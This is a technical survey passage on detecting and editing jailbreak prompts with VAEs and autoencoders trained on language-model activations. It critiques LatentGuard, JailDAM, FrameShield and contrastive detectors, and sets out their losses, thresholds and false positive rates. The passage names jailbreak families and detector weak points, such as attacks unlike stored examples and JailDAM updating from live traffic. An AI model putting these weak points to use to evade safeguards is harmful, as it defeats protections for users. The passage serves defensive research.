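The other 2,000 entries have no labels and hold the remaining information the decoder uses to rebuild the activation, such as the topic and language. A request about violence disguised with DRA is labelled 1 for violence and DRA, and 0 for the other 50 labelled entries. A harmless prompt is labelled 1 for the benign flag and 0 for every attack strategy.

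Training turns each labelled entry z into a probability s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and compares it with the label y:

label loss = −[ y ln s + (1 − y) ln(1 − s) ]

An entry of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. The loss is then 0.13 if the label is 1 and 2.13 if it is 0, so the training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. An entry of 0 gives a loss of 0.69 for either label.

The labels for attack type and method came from a commercial firewall that Shu and colleagues do not name. Their employer, HydroX AI, itself sells security software for language models (Chowdhry 2024, *HydroX AI*). Shu and colleagues call the labels "reliable ground truth", but acknowledge among the limitations that the firewall's errors could spread into the code. Some of these errors were avoidable, because researchers who disguise a prompt themselves already know which attack they used.

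### The three-part loss

The full training loss is

loss = 1.0 × reconstruction + 0.2 × labels + 0.2 × penalty

The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version, and the penalty is the KL term from the ELBO. The penalty's weight rises linearly from 0 to 0.2 over the first 10,000 steps, then stays at 0.2. Each step uses 32 examples, so the VAE has processed 320,000 examples by step 10,000, counting repeats.

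Shu and colleagues report that the reconstruction loss fell below 0.1, the label loss settled around 0.3 and the penalty stayed below 1. Taking 0.08 and 0.9 as plausible values for the first and last of these, the total is

0.08 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.32

The penalty makes up more than half of this. The published settings also include a "sparsity coefficient" of 0.001, but no term in the published loss uses it.

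### What the reported losses could mean

Shu and colleagues do not say whether these figures are sums or averages over the entries. For the penalty, the sum is 2,052 times the average. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) shows that the total penalty, averaged over inputs, is an upper limit on the information that the code carries about the input. If the total over all 2,052 entries were below 1 nat, the code could not identify which of three equally likely prompts it came from, since that takes ln 3, or 1.10 nats. Telling apart 30 equally common harm categories takes 3.4 nats.

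A total of 0.9 nats would also be too little to reconstruct activations faithfully. If an activation is normally distributed along one direction, explaining 90% of the variance in that direction takes ½ × ln 10, or 1.15 nats, and activations vary along many directions. The reported figure is therefore presumably an average per entry. The total would then be about 1,850 nats, which is more than enough for faithful reconstruction.

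The low reconstruction loss does not confirm this reading, because it may be an average too. If the activations have a variance of 0.08 in each coordinate, a decoder that ignored the code and always produced the average activation would also have an average squared error of 0.08. It would help to know the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the error to the variance. That decoder would score 0 and a perfect one 1.

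It is also unclear whether the reported label loss of 0.3 is a sum over the 52 entries or an average. If each entry ignored the activation and always predicted how common its label was, the losses would add up to at most 9.1, or 0.175 per entry, because each prompt has at most one category and one strategy. A sum of 0.3 would therefore mean that the code fits the labels almost perfectly, while an average of 0.3 would be worse than these constant guesses.

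The entries can still be useful despite a poor average loss, because the penalty pulls every entry towards zero, which makes its predictions less confident. For example, an entry that was always 1.05 from zero on the correct side would have a loss of 0.3 but never misclassify a prompt.

For editing, Shu and colleagues kept the entries that were more than 90% accurate, but accuracy is a weak test for rare labels. If a category covers one prompt in 30, an entry that always predicts "no" is 96.7% accurate and detects nothing. Measuring each entry's recall at a fixed false positive rate would reveal such failures.

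### Choosing the layer and the token

The layers are described inconsistently. The method is described for the 24th layer, but the experimental settings list even-numbered layers with "layer index 11–25", and the recommended layers in the results are 13 to 17 for harmless prompts and 15 to 23 for attacks. These numbers are consistent if the index starts at zero, so that the 12th layer has index 11, the 24th has index 23 and the 26th has index 25. It is still unclear whether the main results came from one layer or several, and whether each layer had its own VAE.

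The phrase "MLP residual activations" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the MLP's output or the sum of its output and input. An MLP is the feed-forward step of a layer, and the layer adds the output of this step to its input. If the VAE rebuilds only the output, the input still reaches later layers unchanged, including everything that earlier layers contributed. If the VAE rebuilds the sum, the input also has to pass through the decoder, and reconstruction errors do more damage. A defender should record which vector the VAE uses, because the same percentage error can be harmless in one and serious in the other.

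Middle layers are a reasonable choice for a defence that edits activations. An early layer may not have combined the words into a request yet, and a change at a late layer has few remaining layers in which to affect the answer. Chua and colleagues and Wu and colleagues also found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal were nearly unrelated in late layers. If the VAE is only for detection, the defender can pick the layer with the best results on new attack families.

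Shu and colleagues do not say which tokens they used for training, although their edit changes the activations of the whole sequence. If they trained on every token, some identical activations had contradictory labels, because a token's activation in these models depends only on that token and those before it. Two prompts that begin "Explain how to make" have the same activations for those words, even if one asks about bread and the other about a bomb. If half the prompts with this opening are harmful, the best possible prediction for those tokens is a 50% chance of harm.

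Training only on the last token avoids the contradiction, but the VAE then never learns to reconstruct the activations of earlier tokens, which is a problem if the edit also covers them. A compromise is to reconstruct the activations of all tokens but apply the label loss only at the last token of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group most clearly by harmfulness.

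The labels should also match the purpose of the position. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a refusal probe trained on final hidden states. Its refusal examples were harmful prompts whose responses contained phrases such as "I'm sorry" in the first 32 tokens, and its non-refusal examples came from harmless prompts. A probe could separate these two sets by detecting harmfulness rather than refusal, and a VAE entry trained on the same data would have the same flaw. To avoid it, the training data would need to include harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses.

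### When the decoder ignores the code

In posterior collapse, the code carries little or no information and the decoder learns not to use it. *λ-VAE* (2026) notes that collapse can be partial or complete. If some of LatentGuard's 2,000 unlabelled entries collapse, those entries are unused, but if most of them do, the rebuilt activation loses much of what the prompt was about.

A VAE can reach a good ELBO even when its code carries almost no information. Alemi and colleagues built a small artificial data set in which the true code carried 0.5 nats of information. A VAE with a very flexible decoder modelled the data almost perfectly, yet its code carried only 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same networks to hold the penalty at 0.5 nats, the code recovered the two groups in the data. A decoder that outputs a single vector with fixed noise is much less flexible than theirs, so decoder flexibility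 is less likely to cause this problem in a VAE trained on activations.

The scale of the loss is probably a bigger risk. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived an approximate rule for VAEs with a Gaussian decoder. The code collapses completely when the decoder's assumed noise variance exceeds the data's variance in every direction. They confirmed this threshold on artificial data and found that the largest variances in the preprocessed CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST image datasets were about 24 and 22, respectively.

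LatentGuard's loss has no explicit noise variance, but the weights imply one. For noise variance v, the negative ELBO is, up to a constant,

squared error / (2v) + penalty

Leaving out the label loss and dividing the rest by 0.2 gives 5 × squared error + penalty. If both terms are sums, 1/(2v) is 5 and v is 0.1. If the squared error is averaged over 4,096 coordinates and the penalty over 2,052 entries, v is about 0.2. If the squared error is an average and the penalty is a sum, v is about 410. This last combination is an easy mistake to make in code, and under the rule it would collapse a VAE trained on either of those image collections. We can therefore infer little from the weights 1.0 and 0.2 without the missing detail about averaging.

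Even if it doesn't collapse completely, a VAE trained without labels can lose the information a defender needs most. Like PCA, it favours the directions along which activations vary most, so it may drop a small but consistent difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The label loss counters this by training the encoder to keep that difference.

Raising the penalty's weight makes the code simpler and the reconstruction worse. Lowering it does the reverse, but also puts less pressure on codes to stay close to the prior, so an edited code is more likely to fall in a region where the decoder was not trained. The warm-up does not change the final objective, so if collapse is the best solution at the final weight, the warm-up only delays it. Li and colleagues similarly argue that collapse is "not merely an optimization failure".

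The decoder in a supervised VAE could also largely ignore the 52 labelled entries, and the penalty would not show this. The label loss depends only on the encoder's output, so it does not train the decoder to use those entries. If the decoder rebuilt the activation mostly from the 2,000 unlabelled entries, the code would work for detection but not for editing. To check, a defender can change one labelled entry, leave the rest alone and measure how far the decoded activation moves. Repeating this for all 52 entries takes minutes and does not require the language model to generate text.

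### Why the entries need labels

A code is disentangled when each entry represents one property of the data and changes independently of the others. Many early researchers hoped that VAEs would learn such codes without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the data alone cannot guarantee this. For any prior whose entries are independent, there are infinitely many ways to mix the entries so that every new entry depends on every old one, while the overall distribution of codes stays the same.

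Take a code with one entry for harmfulness, h, and one for writing style, w, both standard normal. Now define two new entries:

a = (h + w) / √2

b = (h − w) / √2

a and b are also independent and standard normal, and a decoder that first undoes the mixing produces the same activations as before. Raising h by 1 changes both a and b by about 0.7, and a defender who raises a changes harmfulness and style together. Since both versions produce the same data, a defender cannot tell from any amount of unlabelled data which one has the meaningful entries.

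Under the theorem, a useful code can still appear by luck. The network design and the data's structure may make some codes more likely than others, though nothing ensures that these codes separate harm from style. To see what happens in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image data sets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

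A follow-up, *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues, 2019), added the same kind of label loss that LatentGuard uses. In 70.5% of comparisons with 100 labelled images, training on the labels worked better than using them only to choose among finished models. The results were only slightly worse when each label had a 10% chance of being random.

This is good evidence that labels can assign meanings to entries, but prompts differ from these images in several ways. A firewall's labelling errors are probably systematic, so they don't tend to cancel out as random errors do. If the firewall marks harmless questions about killing a Python process as violent, the encoder learns to do the same. These mistakes would count as correct on a test set labelled by the same firewall, so a defender needs a sample that people have labelled independently.

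The properties in the image data also varied independently, so any shape could appear at any size. In LatentGuard's labels, a benign prompt never has an attack strategy. No prompt is therefore labelled as both DRA and benign, so either the DRA entry or the benign flag could learn to recognise the DRA template instead of harm. Harmless requests with the same disguises, like those that Zhang, Liu and colleagues created for *Align in Depth*, would break this link. Labelled harmless prompts that contain alarming words would help for the same reason.

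Finally, Locatello and colleagues usually labelled every property that varied in the images, which they distinguish from the harder case where only some properties have labels and the rest stay mixed together. LatentGuard is in the harder case, with 2,000 unlabelled entries. The label loss puts harmfulness into certain entries but does not remove it from the others. After an edit, the benign flag may mark a prompt as harmless while dozens of unlabelled entries still carry signs of harm, and the decoder has to combine this conflicting information.

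*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposed a measure that can reveal such duplication. For each property, it takes the information that the most informative entry carries about the property, subtracts what the second most informative entry carries, and divides by the total information in the property. A benign flag that is 1 for half of all prompts contains 0.69 nats. If the labelled entry carries 0.5 nats about the flag and an unlabelled entry carries 0.4, the score is 0.14 out of a maximum of 1. Shu and colleagues describe their code as disentangled but give no measurement of this kind.

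With labels, the defender knows in advance what each labelled entry is supposed to represent, a clear advantage over sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels. But labels also weaken one of the main arguments for using a VAE, that it can learn from unlabelled data too. In one of the image experiments, VAEs that also learned from unlabelled images did better than networks trained only on the label loss. A defender with a few hundred hand-labelled prompts and millions of unlabelled ones could benefit in the same way. LatentGuard has firewall labels for its training prompts, so it gains less from this. A simple probe trained on the same labels would be a fair comparison for its labelled entries.

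### Adversarial Prompt Disentanglement

*Disentangling Adversarial Prompts* (Fang and Fang, 2026) uses a VAE to try to separate the malicious and benign parts of a prompt. Its defence, Adversarial Prompt Disentanglement, does not need access to the protected model, so it can be used with any chatbot, but it cannot draw on the chatbot's own activations. Instead, a separate text encoder such as BERT turns each token into an embedding of 768 numbers, and the VAE compresses the prompt's embeddings into a code of 128 numbers.

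The system also builds a graph whose nodes are the prompt's words or phrases, with stronger links between those that have similar embeddings. It calculates several numbers from the graph, including one that is small when the graph nearly splits into two groups. A small transformer uses these numbers and the VAE's code to classify the prompt. If it classifies the prompt as adversarial, the system removes or rephrases the malicious parts and sends the edited prompt to the language model.

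Fang and Fang tested the system on three collections with 21,000 prompts in total, using 70% of them for training. Detection accuracy averaged 92.3%, with a false positive rate of 3.7%, and harmful outputs fell by 87.4%. The defence took 12.3 milliseconds per prompt. On 1,000 attacks written with techniques absent from the training data, such as new kinds of paraphrase, accuracy was 89.7%. The collections are hard to identify. For the one called JailBreakBench, for example, the paper cites a survey of jailbreaks, and for ToxicPrompts it cites a data set with a different name.

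The central claim is that the VAE's penalty makes the malicious half of the code, a, independent of the benign half, b. To support it, Fang and Fang write the penalty for a prompt x as

KL( q(a,b|x) ‖ p(a,b) ) = KL( q(a,b|x) ‖ p(a) p(b) ) + dependence between a and b given x

But their prior is a standard normal, for which p(a,b) equals p(a) p(b). The left side therefore equals the first term on the right, so the equation holds only if the dependence is zero. A correct version would have separate penalties for a and b on the right, plus the dependence between them.

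The argument fails even with the corrected formula. The usual VAE encoder draws separate noise for each entry, so a and b are already independent once the prompt is fixed, and penalising their dependence given the prompt has no effect.

The halves can still be closely related across prompts. Suppose the encoder centres both a and b at 2 for every malicious prompt and at −2 for every benign one, with a little independent noise in each. For any single prompt, a and b are independent. Across the whole data set, however, b is almost always positive when a is, so neither half isolates a separate property of the prompt.

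Independence across the data set is a different quantity, called total correlation, which *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (2025) defines using the codes of all the training examples together. Chen and colleagues showed that a VAE's average penalty is the sum of three parts:

- the information that the code carries about each particular input
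- the total correlation between its entries
- how far each entry's overall distribution is from the prior

The ordinary penalty thus somewhat discourages dependence across prompts, but it also discourages the code from carrying information. Fang and Fang give it a weight of 0.5, half its weight in the standard ELBO. With a weight of 1, their detection accuracy fell to 89.7%.

Penalising total correlation directly is harder, because its exact value depends on every example in the data set. Chen and colleagues estimate it from small batches. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) instead trains an extra classifier to distinguish real codes from codes whose entries are independent, and uses its output to estimate the penalty. In image experiments by Locatello and colleagues, the randomly drawn codes became less correlated as such penalties grew stronger, but the encoder's means, which researchers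 normally use as the code, generally became more correlated.

Making the halves independent would also not be enough, because the VAE's loss contains no label marking which half is malicious. If the halves are the same size, swapping them and adjusting the networks to match leaves the loss unchanged. The classifier uses labels, but only to judge the whole prompt. Fang and Fang give no rule for tracing part of the code back to the words the system should remove.

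The evidence for separation is a plot of the codes of 50 adversarial and 50 benign prompts, which form two clusters with little overlap. This shows that the code differs between the two types of prompt, but not that it separates the malicious and benign parts of a single prompt. Showing that would require changing only the malicious words and checking that b stays the same, then changing only the benign words and checking that a stays the same.

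Removing the VAE lowers detection accuracy from 92.3% to 82.7%, which is the paper's best evidence that the VAE helps. But the VAE's 128-number code is the classifier's only direct source of information about the text, so without it the classifier has just the graph features. Almost any reasonable summary of the embeddings might have recovered the lost accuracy. Replacing the VAE with an ordinary autoencoder or PCA of the same output size would test whether using a VAE in particular helps.

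## Turning the VAE into a detector

A defender can use a trained VAE to score each prompt and flag those that score above a threshold. Reconstruction error, the ELBO and the distance of a prompt's code from benign codes all measure how unusual the prompt is. The labelled entries measure how closely a prompt resembles known harm.

Most published tests of these scores use plain autoencoders, and Fang and Fang's VAE works on text embeddings instead of activations. So the evidence for a VAE trained on a language model's activations is mostly indirect.

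### Four scores from one VAE

MagNet, an early defence for image classifiers, used reconstruction error as a score. Using the encoder's mean μ as the code, instead of a random draw, gives a prompt the same score every time. A defender who scores every token should average the errors rather than sum them, because a sum would give longer prompts higher scores.

Reconstruction error can only detect attacks if the VAE reconstructs them badly. LatentGuard's training data includes harmful requests and jailbreaks, so its VAE has learned to reconstruct their activations too. A low error would therefore not indicate that a prompt is safe. A defender who wants to rely on reconstruction error should train the VAE only on benign prompts.

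The negative ELBO adds a KL penalty on the code to the reconstruction error, so it can flag an activation that the decoder reconstructs well from an unusual code. A high value can mean either that the activation is improbable under the VAE or that the encoder's distribution is a poor approximation of the true posterior for that input.

The distance score compares a prompt's code with the codes of known benign prompts. Ordinary distance treats all entries alike, although some vary much more than others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

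D(z) = √( (z − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m) )

where m is the average benign code and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. If two uncorrelated entries have standard deviations of 0.1 and 2, a shift of 1 counts as 10 in the first entry and only 0.5 in the other. For a code with 2,052 entries, like LatentGuard's, the inverse of the sample covariance exists only with at least 2,053 benign prompts. With fewer, the defender can blend the sample covariance with a simpler matrix or use only some of the entries.

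The labelled entries work as an ordinary classifier, and the defender can use the benign flag alone or combine the entries for harm. If the defender takes the highest of LatentGuard's 30 harm categories, the false alarms add up. If each entry flagged 1% of harmless prompts independently of the others, together they would flag 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. The defender should therefore set one threshold on the combined score.

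A classifier of this kind can still miss well-disguised harmful requests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested a prompt classifier on diffusion language models, which fill in a whole response over several steps instead of writing one token at a time. The classifier did well on plain harmful requests and on PAIR's reworded ones, but missed more of the attacks that obscure the intent or restructure the input. Before these models produce any of the response, they also compute activations for the positions it will fill, and a classifier on those activations caught many of the missed attacks. A standard chat model has no such activations before it starts its answer.

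### Why a high likelihood can mislead

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that a model of benign data can give unfamiliar inputs a higher likelihood than familiar ones. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 itself. The models seemed to capture low-level statistics of the images more than their meaning. For one simplified type of model, the problem would persist whatever parameter values it learned.

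For example, suppose a model has learned a standard normal distribution. Data from that distribution have an average log density of −1.42 under the model. Data with the same mean but half the standard deviation average −1.04, so they score higher than the data the model learned from.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that a model's highest-density values may be unlike any it normally produces. LatentGuard's code has 2,052 entries, and the prior density is highest where every entry is zero. A code drawn from this prior almost never falls near zero, because its squared length is about 2,052, with a standard deviation of 64. The zero code's log density is still about 1,026 nats higher than a typical code's.

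Their remedy is to test whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data. For a single prompt, a simple version flags it when

| log p(x) − average log p on benign prompts | > ε

so that a likelihood can be too high as well as too low. A defender can substitute the ELBO for log p(x). In experiments on images, their test detected the unfamiliar collections in several cases where likelihood alone had failed.

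*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) gives another explanation. Likelihoods tend to be higher for simple images, whatever the images show, so the score should account for an estimate of each image's complexity. The corrected score is similar to a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two models fit the same input.

These results come from images and may not carry over fully to activations. But a VAE could plausibly reconstruct the activations from a repetitive jailbreak template more accurately than those from a subtle harmless question. Plotting the scores of known attacks beside those of benign prompts would show whether the attacks score unusually low rather than unusually high.

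### Setting a threshold

The benign prompts used to set the threshold should not be in the VAE's training data, because a VAE usually reconstructs its training data better than new inputs. With 999 held-out benign prompts, the defender can set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. A new benign prompt from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold. This holds for any distribution of scores.

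The 1% false positive rate is an average over many possible samples of 999 prompts. For any one sample, the actual rate is usually between about 0.5% and 1.7%, and a larger sample narrows this range.

With one attack in a thousand prompts, most flags are still wrong at a false positive rate of 1%. Of 1,000,000 prompts, a detector with 90% recall at this rate flags 900 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct is

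900 / (900 + 9,990) = 8.3%

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, 98.9% of the same detector's flags would be correct. In the realistic case, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%, with the same recall, for half of its flags to be correct.

Refusing every flagged prompt would therefore turn away about eleven harmless prompts for each harmful one. A better use of such a detector is to send flagged prompts to a slower, more accurate classifier, which would then process only about 1% of the traffic.

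### Autoencoders trained on safe inputs

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, used reconstruction error to detect attacks on models that take images as well as text. A linear probe at each layer first estimates the probability that the input is unsafe. The detector keeps only the layers where the probe was at least 90% accurate and combines their probabilities into a short vector, one per layer. A plain autoencoder then reconstructs this vector, rather than the activations themselves, and the reconstruction error is the score.

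The probes were trained on 100 pairs of safe and unsafe inputs, and the autoencoder on 320 safe inputs. The training data contained no jailbreaks, but the probes' data included plain harmful requests from AdvBench. The detector therefore combines what the probes learned about harmful requests with a test for unusual patterns across layers.

Across three models and five attacks, the average AUROC was 0.9999. However, the safe and attacked inputs differed in much more than harmfulness. The safe inputs were 400 questions about images from SEED-Bench, a general benchmark. For four of the attacks, the attacked inputs were 400 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, altered by the attack. The fifth, HADES, came with its own data. Some attacks distort the image, and one, MML, encrypts the request and has the model decrypt it. The detector could have separated the two sets partly by the distortion,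 the encrypted format or the type of question. A test with harmless requests altered in the same ways, like the one Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran for text jailbreaks, would show how much these differences contributed.

The results depend on the choice of safe questions. When Liang and colleagues took the safe inputs from another benchmark, MM-Vet2, the average AUROC fell to between 0.968 and 0.982. On LLaVA, harmless MM-Vet2 questions had an average reconstruction error of 0.107, about eleven times the average for SEED-Bench.

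This fall in AUROC is small, but the problem is larger at low false positive rates. On another model, CogVLM, the MML attacks all had errors between 0.19 and 0.26. Their AUROC of 0.891 against MM-Vet2 means that, on average, 11% of the harmless questions scored above an MML attack. A threshold that flagged only 1% of these questions would almost certainly miss nearly all the MML attacks.

A threshold set on one collection may also be wrong for another. Liang and colleagues used about 200 harmless items from another benchmark, MOAT, and set the threshold at the 90th percentile, which flags 10% of them. For LLaVA, this threshold was 0.075. The published F1 score of 0.988 implies that it flagged only about 10 of the 400 SEED-Bench questions. But the average error on MM-Vet2 was 0.107, so the false alarm rate there was probably much higher.

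A VAE's reconstruction error may work poorly on raw activations. In one comparison, they replaced the layer probabilities with the raw activations of all layers, and the average AUROC fell to between 0.15 and 0.48, which is worse than guessing. The attacks usually had smaller errors than the safe inputs, much as the house numbers had higher likelihoods than the photographs in CIFAR-10. Combining all layers gives a vector of more than 100,000 numbers for LLaVA, far too many to model well with a few hundred examples. A VAE trained on one layer and many more prompts might do better, but the defender would have to test it.

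Without the autoencoder, flagging an input if any layer's probability exceeded that layer's highest value on safe validation inputs gave an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.88. This suggests that the pattern across layers is useful. Fairer baselines for the autoencoder would be the average of the layer probabilities or a Mahalanobis distance on the same short vector.

*JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also trains a plain autoencoder on safe inputs, but does not use the protected model's activations. GPT-4o first turns content policies into short descriptions of unsafe concepts, 40 for each category of harm. CLIP, a separate model that represents images and text in the same space, converts these descriptions into vectors. For each new input, the detector computes how strongly the text and image match every stored concept. The autoencoder reconstructs these match scores, and the detector treats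 a high reconstruction error as a sign of harm.

The detector also changes its stored concepts while in use. When an input triggers an update, the detector subtracts a weighted sum of the closest concepts from the input's vector and stores the remainder in place of the concept it has used least. The description of the trigger is inconsistent, because a strong best match triggers an update in the formula but a weak one does in the overview. Updating from live traffic may also let an attacker influence the detector.

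The detector's overall AUROC across three collections of attacks was 0.955, compared with 0.851 for the next-best detector. In a separate comparison, the updates raised AUROC from 0.904 to 0.947 on MM-SafetyBench, from 0.838 to 0.945 on FigStep, and from 0.853 to 0.873 on JailBreakV-28K. The AUROC for JailBreakV-28K is 0.947 in the main results, rather than 0.873, so the effect of the updates on that collection is unclear.

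Nian and colleagues also tested a system that added a warning to the prompt when the detector flagged an input, then relied on the model to refuse. On GPT-4o mini, this raised the refusal rate for MM-SafetyBench attacks from 48% to 98%, and the model refused few harmless inputs. The harmless test questions all came from the same benchmark family, MM-Vet, so this test provides little evidence about other kinds of harmless input.

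### Separating the goal from the framing

Some attacks change only the framing of a harmful goal, for example by presenting it as a scene in a film script. To catch them, Farzam and colleagues built ReDAct, a plain autoencoder designed to store the goal in one half of its code and the framing in the other. Their detector, FrameShield, then flags prompts with unusual framing.

The training data started from existing jailbreaks and harmless prompts. GPT-4.1 rewrote each prompt with new goals in the same framing and with new framings for the same goal. Adding plain versions of the goals brought the total to 6,269 prompts. These formed about 87,000 pairs that share a goal and 89,000 that share a framing.

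ReDAct's loss has three main parts:

loss = contrastive loss + λ₁ × overlap + λ₂ × reconstruction error

The contrastive loss brings the goal codes of two prompts together if they share a goal, and pushes them apart from the goal codes of other prompts. With a similarity of s⁺ for the matching pair, sⱼ for the other prompts and a temperature of τ, the loss for one pair is

−ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ) ]

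With τ = 1 and one other prompt, the loss is 0.31 if the matching pair has a similarity of 1 and the other prompt has a similarity of 0. If the two similarities are equal, the loss is 0.69. The framing codes have a loss of the same form.

The overlap is the average squared inner product of a prompt's goal and framing codes, so it is zero when the two are perpendicular. Training also uses gradient reversal, which penalises the encoder when one half of the code contains information that belongs in the other. Farzam and colleagues adjust λ₁ to leave some overlap, because only some combinations of goal and framing make a coherent prompt.

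Unlike Adversarial Prompt Disentanglement, this approach uses the pairs to determine which half of the code should hold which property. But the separation is far from complete. On four language models, the identity of the framing explained 22% to 29% of the variance in the framing code, and the identity of the goal explained 18% to 20%. The framing code therefore contains almost as much information about the goal as about the framing, so an unusual goal could raise the detector's score even when the framing is ordinary.

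FrameShield scores a prompt in four steps:

1. It computes the average and covariance of the framing codes of about 1,200 benign prompts.
2. It rescales a new prompt's framing code so that every direction has the same variance among benign prompts.
3. It drops the directions that accounted for 80% of the benign variance before rescaling.
4. It adds up the squares of the remaining coordinates.

The score thus measures deviation in directions where benign framings vary little. If benign codes follow a normal distribution, the score follows a chi-squared distribution, from which the defender can calculate a threshold for a 5% false positive rate. Real codes may not be normal, so it is safer to set the threshold using held-out benign prompts.

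Across eight language models, FrameShield at the last layer was 58–82% accurate on harmful prompts from the training corpus. Choosing the layer using harmful calibration prompts raised the range to 74–94%, but it means the better variant needs more than benign data. The comparison method, JBShield, which also looks for anomalies in activations, was 59–75% accurate.

In another test, on the original jailbreaks, FrameShield had higher accuracy than JBShield but a lower F1 score on both Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. On Mistral-7B, FrameShield had an accuracy of 92% and an F1 score of 0.64, compared with 88% and 0.88 for JBShield. Recall at a fixed false positive rate would make the comparison clearer, because accuracy depends on the mix of prompts in the test.

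Detecting unusual framing also has limits that better separation would not remove. A bare request for a poison recipe has no framing to detect, so the system would need another defence against it. A writer who asks for help with a tense film scene may use the same framing as an attacker, and FrameShield could flag the prompt even if the goal code correctly marked it as harmless.

### When new but harmless prompts look malicious

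Detectors trained only on benign data tend to mistake unfamiliar prompts for malicious ones. Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* by adding harmless inputs from new domains, such as questions about medical images, to JailDAM's test. JailDAM's recall fell only from 97.6% to 94.5%, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 94.9% to 56.9%, and its AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.706.

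They also found that JailDAM's original test was easy. A Mahalanobis distance on one middle layer of LLaVA, fitted only to benign inputs, reached an AUROC of 0.994, compared with JailDAM's 0.955. The same method reached 0.977 using vectors from FLAVA, a general image-text model with no access to LLaVA's activations. Good results on this test therefore do not show that a detector detects malicious intent. The Mahalanobis distance is a baseline that a VAE should beat. Some detectors combine such distances from several layers.

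Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, found that both jailbreaks and harmless typos produce unusual activations. They used sparse autoencoders, whose codes have many entries but only a few active ones for any given input. Their score adds two terms:

score = reconstruction error / typical error + Σᵢ zᵢ ln( (1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ )

where zᵢ is the value of entry i and pᵢ is how often that entry is active in the training data. An entry with a value of 1 adds 4.6 if it is active for 1% of training examples, and nothing if it is active for half of them.

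In a small model trained on stories without typos, putting a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more entries. Typos in 5% of words lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 66.7% to 51.0%. Unusual activations can therefore be a useful sign that the model will perform badly. But refusing prompts on that basis would penalise people who type carelessly or write in a second language.

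The remedy that Hua and colleagues propose is to compare each prompt with malicious examples as well as benign ones:

score = distance to the nearest benign cluster − distance to the nearest malicious cluster

Suppose that benign prompts centre on 0 and malicious ones on 6 along a single axis, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. An unusual harmless prompt at −5 and an attack at 5 are equally far from the benign centre, so a detector trained only on benign prompts scores both 5. The contrastive score subtracts the distance to the malicious centre, which gives 5 − 11 = −6 for the harmless prompt and 5 − 1 = 4 for the attack.

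This score approximates the log of a likelihood ratio:

ln [ p(x | malicious) / p(x | benign) ]

The ratio also addresses part of the likelihood problem, because anything that affects an activation's likelihood equally for both groups cancels out. A defender could train one VAE on benign prompts and another on malicious ones, and use the difference between their ELBOs. With a single VAE trained on both, they could compare how far a prompt's latent code is from the benign and malicious codes.

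Hua and colleagues tested the idea with plain autoencoders by giving JailDAM a second one, trained on malicious inputs. They also built two detectors, MCD and KCD, that use the model's activations. To choose a layer, they used pairs of prompts with nearly identical wording, such as one about sniping deals at an online shop and one about sniping people there. They trained a small network to reduce each last-token activation to 256 numbers. MCD uses Mahalanobis distances to groups of benign and malicious examples, while KCD uses distances to the 50th-nearest example of each kind. The table gives the results on a harder benchmark, where the activation detectors use layer 16 of LLaVA.

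| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM, one autoencoder | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM, two autoencoders | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| KCD | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| MCD | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |

The second autoencoder clearly helped, but at the chosen thresholds it mostly raised recall and hardly reduced false positives. MCD's false positive rate is far too high for a public service. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, only about one in 157 of its flags would be correct. On Qwen2.5-VL, the layer with the best AUROC had an even higher false positive rate of 24.2%.

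Hua and colleagues chose thresholds that balanced accuracy and F1. They suggest that a stricter threshold could bring the false positive rate below 1% with high recall. A high AUROC is not enough to show this, so they would need to report recall at that false positive rate.

The network that reduces the activations may also learn differences between data sources, since part of its loss groups examples by data set. The benchmark partly addresses this concern by testing on a type of attack absent from training. MCD's false positive rate on LLaVA also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points over 20 runs and a low of 2.8%. Hua and colleagues attribute the variation to training a network with about a million parameters on only 2,000 examples.

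One of the main advantages of anomaly detection is that it needs no examples of attacks, and adding malicious examples gives this up. An attack unlike any stored example may be closer to the benign groups. When Hua and colleagues tested attacks that build up to a harmful request over several messages, both detectors failed without examples of this kind. Adding five to ten examples to the training data improved performance sharply, and the detectors still caught the original attacks reliably.

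## Refusing by editing the code

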